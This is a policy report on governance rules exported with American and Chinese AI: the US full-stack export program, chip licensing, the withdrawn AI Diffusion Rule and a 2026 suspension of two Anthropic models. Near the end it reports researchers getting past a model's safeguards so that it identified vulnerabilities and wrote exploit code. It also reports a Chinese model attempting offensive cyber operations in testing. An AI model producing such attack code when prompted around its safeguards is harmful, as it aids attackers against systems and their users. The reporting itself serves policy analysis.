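# AI governance rules exported with American and Chinese AI technology

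## How rules travel with exported AI technology

The United States and China supply most of the world's advanced AI. They control about ninety per cent of the computing power for developing and running the most capable systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). When a third country, meaning any other country, buys or uses AI from either, the deal may include a licence that forbids resale, equipment built to a particular technical standard, a model that declines certain questions, or an invitation to join an organization. These conditions, standards, built-in settings and memberships make up the supplier's governance package.

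Both governments set out their plans in a single week of July 2025. On 23 July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, listed in the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It called for exporting American "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards" to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that countries left waiting would turn to America's rivals. The think tank CNAS (2025) saw this as a change from the Biden administration, which had relied on restricting chip exports and whose January 2025 proposal for worldwide rules on computing power had provoked a backlash among allies. Three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese one in Shanghai, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It called for helping developing countries with infrastructure and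 training, and for making the United Nations the main channel of governance. The plan built on an October 2023 initiative of Xi Jinping's, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) by the American standards body ANSI. A further plan, on international cooperation in eight areas, followed a year later, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

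### What a supplier still controls after the sale

The layers needed to run AI are called the AI stack. President Trump listed five in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), signed the same day as the Action Plan. They are hardware (chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking), data pipelines and labeling systems, models, security measures, and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. A full-stack package is an offer from one group of suppliers that covers every layer. Grouping cloud services with hardware is a little unhelpful here, because a buyer who owns a chip is in a very different position from one who rents it.

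An exporter may need a government licence to ship an advanced American chip abroad, and officials can attach conditions to that licence. Once the chip is running in a foreign data center, US officials cannot retrieve it. The supplier can still withhold spare parts, software updates, technical support and future shipments, but this pressure works slowly because a data center can run for a good while without them. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed adding location checks on advanced chips and closer monitoring in countries with a high risk of diversion, which is the passing of controlled goods to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Location checks show officials where a chip is but do not switch it off.

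A supplier's hold is stronger when few others could fill the next order. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the most advanced chip-printing machines, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is central to making the chips, and that Nvidia combines leading processors with software that much of the industry already uses. But no supplier controls the whole chain, and the paper notes that American chip designers themselves depend on Asian factories and memory makers.

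A buyer who rents computing power, or uses a model that runs on the developer's servers, has only an account, which the supplier can close in an afternoon. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy in their contracts.

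Developers have the least control over models that users download. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's involvement, and most of the prominent open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The developer has no account to close and cannot recall the file, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer or its government can still hold back the next version, which Woodward and Rogoyski regard as a real possibility for China. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that American export controls limit the hardware that China can obtain but do nothing to stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading abroad. These models still need chips, so a ministry that runs a Chinese model on American processors is subject to some American control over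 the hardware, though nobody has much control over the model.

A supplier that hosts data systems, applications or the security tools around them can cut off the buyer's access. If the buyer has installed a working copy, the supplier can only withhold updates.

### Four ways a rule reaches a buyer

Rules travel most directly as conditions of sale. Under Executive Order 14320, industry groups that want government backing for an export package must comply with American export controls and with policies on who may use the goods. The exporter bears this legal duty, passes it on to the buyer by contract, and can stop deliveries if the buyer doesn't comply.

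Technical standards and product defaults spread rules less visibly. A standard may come from a formal body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or it may be the way the dominant product works. The White House was describing the second kind when it argued in the Action Plan that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that America therefore needed leading ones "founded on American values". Such standards can spread without any formal agreement. A university that builds its teaching software on a foreign model adopts that model's defaults, including which questions it avoids, unless staff notice and change them.

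Rules also travel through agreements and memberships. *South-South cooperation* (Tao, 2025) describes a series of memoranda on AI training and capacity that China has signed with developing countries. It also describes how China uses BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, two groupings in which it has a leading role, to widen that cooperation. Newer groupings include Pax Silica, which the US State Department leads, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A member that ignores a non-binding commitment could lose some goodwill and perhaps its priority for benefits, but it would not face a court case.

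Finally, a supplier can train a country's officials or help them write their laws. Trump's export order directs the State Department to help partner countries move toward "pro-innovation" regulation that suits American AI systems, and MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that the administration is also beginning to send technical experts abroad. China opened a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in July 2025 to build capacity and contribute to widely accepted regulatory frameworks, according to the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). This is probably the slowest of the four routes and also the most lasting, since a supplier can't repeal another country's law the way it can cancel a shipment. However, it also can't make that country's regulators apply the law.

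One project often uses several of these routes at once. A joint center with China is helping Laos develop its own large language model, which involves an agreement, some training and many technical choices that may remain in place for years. The buyer's norms can also shape the supplier's technology. Tao mentions a Chinese-backed laboratory that helped Malaysia create a model compliant with Islamic law.

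### Three things called safety

American and Chinese officials both describe their AI packages as safe or secure, and they may mean any of three things. Security conditions are rules meant to stop theft, diversion or unauthorized use of chips, models or data. Content controls govern the answers a model gives. Frontier safety standards are rules for testing or limiting the most capable models, because those models could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of human control.

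All three appear in the Action Plan. The location checks on chips are a security condition. For content, the White House wanted agencies to contract only with developers whose language models are "free from top-down ideological bias". It also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Finally, it gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons.

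Much less of this is exported. Executive Order 14320 requires every package to include measures for the security and cybersecurity of its models, but it doesn't require anyone to test them for catastrophic capabilities. American testing of that kind is mainly arranged between the government and the developer at home. Under an order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. This arrangement is part of a security program whose tasks, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, include protecting the computer networks of the military and other national security systems. A foreign customer may benefit if testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it,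 but the arrangement imposes no rule on the customer.

The Chinese plan is broader and vaguer. Its point on safety covers risk testing, emergency response, data security and the protection of personal information, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives no threshold at which a model would need testing. A government could do a lot under that point without addressing frontier risks.

An export package can have strict security rules but none for preventing a catastrophe, partly because the rules benefit different people. A supplier's government writes security conditions to protect its own lead, and it controls content because it cares how models treat its politics. A catastrophe would hurt people everywhere, most of whom have no part in the sale, so neither buyer nor seller has much commercial reason to insist on preventing it. The measures also act on different things. Guards and chip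 checks protect the hardware but don't change how the model behaves. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, which it could also attempt from a well-guarded data center.

A change in American vocabulary has made all this harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but the order uses the term for everything American law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set,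 so a spam filter would probably qualify. Trump exempted old rules, contracts and grants, and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The 2025 export order still uses "AI", but newer documents on the same subject may use "SI", for "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the State Department's Pax Silica page used both in December 2026. In an American agreement, "Super Intelligence" means AI of any kind, and the term does not show whether anyone must test a frontier model.

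### Fragmentation and leverage

Two claims about this competition need testing. The first is that it causes fragmentation, where countries follow incompatible safety standards or do not accept each other's tests. The second is that exports give each supplier leverage to enforce safety standards, because it can grant or withhold technology to make buyers comply.

Two countries can have quite different AI laws and still accept the same test report, so not every difference between their rules should count as fragmentation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes American regulation as largely the work of separate agencies for separate industries, and Chinese regulation as a complex regime of national standards. Yet China also participates extensively in standards work at ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the paper says that bodies in different regions could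 adopt each other's standards. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), warns that the new American name for AI may cause federal terms to diverge from those in international standards. That would inconvenience compliance staff but would not make any two safety tests incompatible.

Better evidence would be a developer who cannot meet one country's safety requirement without breaking another's, or a regulator who rejects a sound test because a laboratory from the other camp ran it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition of rules as a remedy for divergent national standards, so a refusal to recognize results, or the collapse of an arrangement to recognize them, would also count. If countries never shared a frontier safety standard, the export race cannot have split one, although it may have kept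 them from agreeing on one. Blaming the race would also require evidence that a country changed its position because of what it was buying.

A signed agreement is weak evidence of leverage, because the buyer may have promised only what it already planned to do. A convincing case requires proof that the supplier asked for a particular safety measure, that the buyer would otherwise have refused it, that the supplier offered something the buyer could not easily get elsewhere, and that the buyer kept its promise. If a buyer guards its chips because the US government insists, that shows leverage over chip security. It does not show whether the same pressure could secure a frontier safety test, which the supplier's government would first have to request.

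A supplier's power to impose rules depends most on the buyer's alternatives. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* treats digital sovereignty as a practical capacity, which includes being able to change suppliers and negotiate acceptable conditions. The more of that capacity a country has, the less a supplier can demand. Using leverage can also weaken it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to other chokepoints, hubs in the world economy from which a state can cut others off, and their best parallel is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though it was allied with Washington throughout. On this view, the June 2026 shutdown demonstrated American power over hosted models and gave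 every foreign customer a reason to look for alternatives.

Both claims can be true. Suppose Washington made its chip customers adopt one test for dangerous capabilities, Beijing made its partners adopt another, and neither accepted the other's results. Each supplier's leverage would then cause fragmentation. If both required the same test, their leverage would make standards converge. Countries can also end up with incompatible rules without pressure from any supplier, because their officials trained in different places and copied different laws.

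## The American program to export full AI packages

In Executive Order 14320, Trump told the Commerce Department to set up a program to promote full-stack American AI packages abroad. One of its aims, as quoted by CyberScoop, was to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The rules Commerce then wrote deal mostly with who owns the suppliers and how well they protect their computers, although a foreign ministry reading that aim might expect the packages to come with American rules on AI safety.

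### From the order to the first 33 consortia

The Commerce Department had until 21 October 2025 to establish the program, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, but companies could not apply until 1 April 2026. The department's International Trade Administration took applications through 30 June and published the terms in a notice, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A pre-set consortium is a standing team of companies that can supply every layer of the AI stack and does not need to have a buyer yet. American officials put approved packages on a menu that they show to foreign governments and companies.

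Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for the work. Under the call's timetable, the last applicants with complete applications should have had an answer in September. Commerce named its first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

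Commerce designated 33 of the 78 proposals, but it is hard to tell from this how strict the reviewers were. The department set no limit on how many it would accept and promised to designate any proposal it found to be in the national interest. Some of the other 45 may have been rejected, and some may still be awaiting a decision.

By November the program had a new name, the American SI Exports Program, in line with the administration's new term for AI. The office that receives applications also had a new name, and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the main national gateway for exporting the technology. On 30 November a second route into the program opened for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form to win a single deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal calls for, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI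 Consortia*.

### Who may supply the layers

Most conditions in the call concern nationality. Every consortium needs an "anchor member", a lead company headquartered in the United States with no foreign parent. The company that provides the largest share of each layer by value must also belong to the consortium. One company may cover several layers, and there is no minimum number of members, so a large enough firm could in principle apply almost alone.

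Commerce excludes from the program any company that has its legal home or main office in a "country of concern", or that is majority-owned by that country's government, firms or citizens. The 2026 defense authorization act lists these countries, which include China. The individual layers of the package also have their own tests.

| Layer | Main test for suppliers | Exception for a foreign "national champion" |
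|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud services | Presumption of at least 51% US content; disclosure of hardware from countries of concern | Possible |
| Data pipelines and labeling | No company from a country of concern | None |
| AI models | Owner at least 51% American, with separate terms for open-weight models | Possible |
| Security measures | No company from a country of concern | None |
| Applications | No company from a country of concern | None |

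The hardware figure is the share of the hardware's value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. If the hardware in a package costs $100 million, at least $51 million of that should come from American manufacturing. This is awkward for a program built around American chips, because Taiwanese factories make so many of them. But the threshold is only a presumption. A consortium that reaches 51 per cent can still be rejected on other grounds, and Commerce can select one that falls short if it thinks the package serves the national interest. The disclosure rule suggests that officials expected some of the hardware to contain Chinese components and did not mean to ban them all, although a Chinese company cannot be a member or subcontractor.

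For a model to qualify, Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the entity that owns its intellectual property, and no country of concern may own or control that entity. An open-weight model can also meet the 51 per cent rule if an American company handles its deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. A French open-weight model could enter a package this way, but a Chinese one could not, whoever deployed it, which rules out most of the prominent open-weight models. The call has no rule for American models built by retraining Chinese ones, so Commerce would presumably have to decide those case by case.

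In exceptional cases Commerce may approve a package in which a foreign company supplies the models or the largest share of the hardware. It calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise and accepts it only in packages for the company's own country. A French developer's closed model could therefore be at the center of a package for France but not of one for Senegal. This is a real concession to governments that want a domestic model, though the American commerce secretary decides whether they get it. (The American firms in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'* are a separate group, despite the similar name.)

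The nationality rules also apply to firms in the buyer's own market. A consortium may not use a local implementation partner that Chinese investors control, so a buyer whose ministries have relied on such a firm for years must find another installer if it accepts the package.

In return, a designated consortium gets some combination of introductions to foreign officials, a place at program events, faster review of export licences, and referrals to federal lenders. The Next Web reports that the government's Export-Import Bank had more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, which the White House wanted the program to draw on. But designation guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. It does not commit American officials to lobby for the consortium in any particular way, and they may support a rival bid if they think that is better for the country.

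### Security standards without a safety test

Most of the program's governance content is in the call's security layer. The anchor member must describe the package's privacy and security measures and identify the American cybersecurity standards they meet, or "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market".

Commerce names two documents as examples, both from its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to what an organization should achieve, from knowing which systems it has to recovering after an attack. Special Publication 800-53B lists minimum safeguards for federal computer systems, such as access controls and audit logs, with longer lists for systems whose failure would do more damage. Neither document is about what an AI model can do, and both would apply in much the same way to a payroll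 database.

A buyer could adopt American practices by using a package built to these standards. If a health ministry runs its AI on a system that logs access and handles incidents as NIST recommends, its staff will probably learn those routines, and the next system the ministry orders may have to fit them. This influence is quite weak, though, because a consortium can use a comparable framework instead, and the call does not require the buyer to apply NIST standards anywhere else.

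The buyer may not take the security layer. A pre-set consortium has to offer all five layers, but the call allows individual sales that use only some of them. On-demand consortia do not have to offer the full set. A deal for chips and servers alone might therefore include only the cybersecurity that the export licence requires and the customer arranges.

The call does not require applicants to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or resisting human control. It sets no threshold above which a model would need extra safeguards. It also does not mention CAISI, even though CAISI is part of NIST, the agency whose cybersecurity standards Commerce recommends. The closest provision is a line on national security that lets officials weigh export controls, end users, cybersecurity and "other risk-mitigation considerations".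 A reviewer could raise a model's capabilities under that provision, but an applicant would have no way of knowing what result was good enough.

One defense of this is that many packages will contain nothing very dangerous. Commerce accepts specialized models as well as large general ones, and testing a crop-disease classifier for its knowledge of nerve agents would waste effort. But that is a reason to test only the most capable models. The think tank IFP proposes that the packages include "sovereign evaluation capabilities", developed in consultation with CAISI, which the call does not ask for. These would let buyers test models themselves. IFP presents this as a way to build trust in American technology, so it could help sales as well as safety.

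### Testing at home and selling abroad

Another defense is that testing belongs earlier, before a model goes on sale anywhere. Washington has arrangements for this. CAISI has testing agreements with developers, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 covers voluntary early access to new models, and the White House Accord of September 2026 added voluntary commitments by AI companies. If these work well, a model's worst flaws will have been found before it is offered for export, and a second test at that stage would add little.

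However, all of this depends on the developer's cooperation, and the call does not make any of it a condition of designation. A package can be designated even if its developer refuses to share models early. Timing explains part of the gap, because Commerce published the call in April, before the June order and the September accord. CAISI's absence is harder to explain by timing, because its lead role in evaluating frontier models dates from the same day as the export order.

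The administration has included both exports and model testing in a technology deal with Japan, which provides for coordinated AI exports and a refocused partnership between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute, according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). Commerce could still change the export program's terms, since it reserved the right to modify the call by publishing another notice.

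For now, buyers should be careful with the word "trusted", which American officials use often. Announcing the 33 consortia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation". Under the program's rules, a package counts as trusted mainly because of its owners' nationality, its compliance with export controls and its cybersecurity. Designation shows that officials have reviewed those things, but not that anyone has checked how the model could be misused.

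### The Salesforce package

Salesforce, the American business software company, has one of the 33 designations. Its package, as Stan describes it, covers most of the layers with the company's own products. Hyperforce, its cloud architecture, runs on American infrastructure and provides the computing. Informatica handles data governance. The models are Salesforce's own xGen family and others from outside developers. The applications are AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user and run on a platform called Agentforce.

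Stan does not describe the security layer. Salesforce must have set out its security measures in the application, because Commerce would have considered the proposal incomplete without them. But applicants may mark commercial information as confidential, so a foreign ministry would probably have to ask Salesforce which standards it follows and who has checked its compliance.

Suppose a ministry in a third country buys this package to answer citizens' questions about benefits. It would use the cloud service through an account, which Salesforce could suspend if American rules changed. The outside models would have to pass the ownership test, so the package could not include a Chinese open-weight model, even if it were cheaper or better in the local language. The call would not prevent the ministry from running one separately on its own machines. The ministry would also have to follow American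 limits on who may use the technology and for what. Meeting these conditions does not mean that CAISI has tested the outside models. It may have tested some, if their developers agreed, and the ministry's best course would be to ask for the results in its contract.

Other American products leave the customer with more control. Microsoft and Armada offer a version of Microsoft's cloud in a portable data center that can run with little or no outside connection, and the customer keeps control of its data and operations. A ministry using one would be much harder to cut off than a Salesforce customer. The program's rules treat both arrangements alike, so a buyer can learn little from a product's place on the menu about how dependent it would become.

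### Whether the deals would have happened anyway

Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it is unclear what the company gains from a designation or what the United States gains by giving it one. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raised this problem in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, five months before Commerce announced its choices. American companies already have good reason to sell AI abroad, and the program could easily become a way of approving deals they would pursue anyway. Officials could then announce a success without having changed what any foreign country bought. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the government to keep the program but run it as economic statecraft, focusing on sales that serve a national purpose and need the help.

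CNAS had made a similar point in December 2025, when it urged the government to spend public money only on exports that matter to national security and that the market would not deliver by itself. The call partly meets this standard. Applicants must identify their foreign competitors in the target market, and Commerce gives a stronger rating to markets where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But Commerce also favors markets with "demonstrated demand," where companies are most likely to sell without help. Applicants do not have to show that a sale would fail without the program, and Commerce may designate a package for any market.

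The government justifies the program as a way to compete with China. In the call, Commerce says the goal is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. When the Department of Commerce (2026) announced the call, William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs the International Trade Administration, argued that American leadership in AI depends on being able to export it to allies. At the launch, he also said the program would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure rests on what the Department of Commerce called "American technology, standards, and values". Fogel called the competition a race that America has to win. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, adds an argument about jobs in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* and wants the program expanded.

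This argument has some merit. A sale that would have happened eventually may be worth much more if it happens before the buyer has built its data center around Chinese equipment, and a quicker licence or a federal loan could speed it up. A small American company may also have no other way to get a meeting with a foreign minister. But the 78 applications that Fogel offered as a sign of success are poor evidence that the program works, because they show only that American companies want government help with their sales, which few people doubted. Better evidence would be a buyer who was leaning toward a Chinese offer, or toward buying nothing, and who chose an American package because of the government's help.

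On 18 November, two days after the designations, the White House announced a set of agreements from Trump's visit to the Philippines and a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila. Stan (2026), in *'Whoever wins SI wins'*, reports that they came to more than $17 billion, including a $12 billion order for Boeing aircraft. The technology agreements included a plan to use the export program to supply the Philippines' sovereign cloud, meaning computing that a government keeps under its own authority. An American consortium is to build a sovereign cloud for the Malaysian government. In Brunei, a state-backed network company intends to award a contract for a data center worth nearly $1 billion, with American vendors involved.

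Several of these are intentions, offers or negotiations. The White House did not name the consortium for Malaysia, so it is impossible to check whether the group was already negotiating there before the program existed. Malaysia also shows how hard it will be to separate the program's effect from that of other policies. A day after the announcement, a new rule began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts American-owned companies that meet certain reporting requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). If Malaysia ends up with an American-run cloud, the exemption may have contributed more than the program did.

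Whether companies need the program to make sales matters for safety as well as for trade policy. If Commerce decided to require a dangerous-capability test for joining, a company that could sell without the program might stay out. A consortium that needed the faster licence or the federal loan would have more reason to accept the test. The requirement would apply to the American supplier, so Commerce could impose it without a foreign government's agreement, and the buyer would receive a tested model without having to adopt an American law.

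## American export licences for chips and models

Export licence requirements are binding, unlike the export program, which companies can ignore if they dislike its terms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out the goods, software and technology that need a government licence before being sent to certain places or customers. The requirement still applies after the first sale, so a Singaporean dealer who resells an American chip may also need a licence.

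The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a worldwide licensing scheme for chips in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models overnight, and in November BIS began to restrict renting computing power to Chinese companies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Exceptions lifted the requirement for favoured buyers.

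These exceptions divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy more or less freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. More than a hundred countries fell in between, each with a cap on the computing power it could import through 2027.

BIS set the cap in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800. The cap was 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count toward the cap.

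A data-center operator could avoid the cap by becoming a "validated end user". Large cloud companies from the United States or the allied tier could build in most countries if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. Operators from the middle tier could apply for a separate, larger allowance in a single country. All validated end users had to screen their staff, guard their buildings, report to BIS and meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems.

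The rule also covered models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a company would have needed authorization to send the trained parameters, or weights, of its most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. Open-weight models were exempt. The threshold for closed models was a total of 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. BIS also claimed authority over some models trained abroad, if the developer had used chips made with American technology.

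This was the first American export rule to single out frontier models, but it set no safety standard for them. A developer with a model above the threshold had to control where the weights went and secure them. The rule did not require anyone to test whether the model could help build a weapon, so a model that had failed such a test could have gone to an approved data center in Japan.

Officials defended the rule as a way to keep advanced models from malicious actors while letting responsible foreign buyers have them, as the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). A worldwide requirement makes sense if the worry is diversion. Controls on China alone let a smuggler order through any country without controls, whereas a cap on each country limits how much can leak through it. The operator rules also used American leverage openly. A company that wanted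 more chips could read in advance what security it had to provide, and every applicant faced the same requirements.

The caps were the hardest part to defend abroad. The EU is a single market, but Germany and France were in the top tier while most members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the middle one. A government planning ten years of AI growth had to wonder what would happen after 2027. Any buyer near its cap also had a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. Commerce said it dropped the rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

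BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply, and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, as part of its remote-access rule. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which parts of the diffusion rule still applied, because some parts had written earlier BIS guidance into law. BIS removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of American controls over chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

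Since BIS never enforced the caps, nobody knows whether they would have kept more chips out of China or driven more buyers toward China. The protests show that allies disliked the rule, but not that they would have bought fewer American chips.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for vetted organizations doing defensive security work. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos models through this program, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

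At 5:21 on Friday evening, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, whether inside or outside the United States, and this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched the two models off for everyone, including Americans, whose access the letter did not restrict.

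Access returned in stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Lutnick's later letters show.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to vetted organizations |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence requirement lifted for listed US organizations and their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn; public access resumed the next day | Controls withdrawn; Anthropic still negotiating wider access |

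The legal controls lasted 18 days. Some foreign customers probably waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not restore everyone's access as soon as the controls ended. On 30 June it was still coordinating with the government over access for its international partners.

### A remote login as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that particular exports need a licence, and his covered every foreigner in the world. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to makers of chips and chip equipment, but usually about particular customers in China, as Just Security explains.

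Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used its power over emerging technologies before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026).

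Both grounds are open to challenge. The military-intelligence regulation concerns named countries, yet Lutnick relied on it for restrictions that also cover civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. Fable 5 users, meanwhile, receive answers to their questions but not the model, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

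On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government names an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told another House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing the usual practice for is-informed letters, which does not quite answer the House members' question about the separate power over emerging technologies.

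A customer with employees in Canada also sued to overturn the order. When Commerce withdrew the controls, the customer got most of what it had asked for, so the episode did little to settle how far the power extends.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which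 might take a few weeks.

This argument is coherent, because a few weeks' delay can help defenders a lot if a new model finds flaws faster than they can repair them. Anthropic itself had held back an earlier Mythos model in April because of its hacking abilities. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told Congress that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risk and that their decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

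Anthropic disputed the evidence but not the principle. It reproduced the Amazon results with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the one piece of attack code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American licence covers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

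The most awkward evidence for the government concerns its own testing center, CAISI, which Kessler named as the part of Commerce that assesses such risks. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought well of the original safeguards, it is hard to see which technical finding justified cutting off every foreigner. Officials may have had classified reasons, or they may have wanted even stronger safeguards for a model with these abilities, but they published no threshold that would let outsiders tell.

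### A safety repair without a safety standard

On paper, the June licence required only keeping foreigners away from two models. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim. An American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a foreign one, and the letter did not restrict him.

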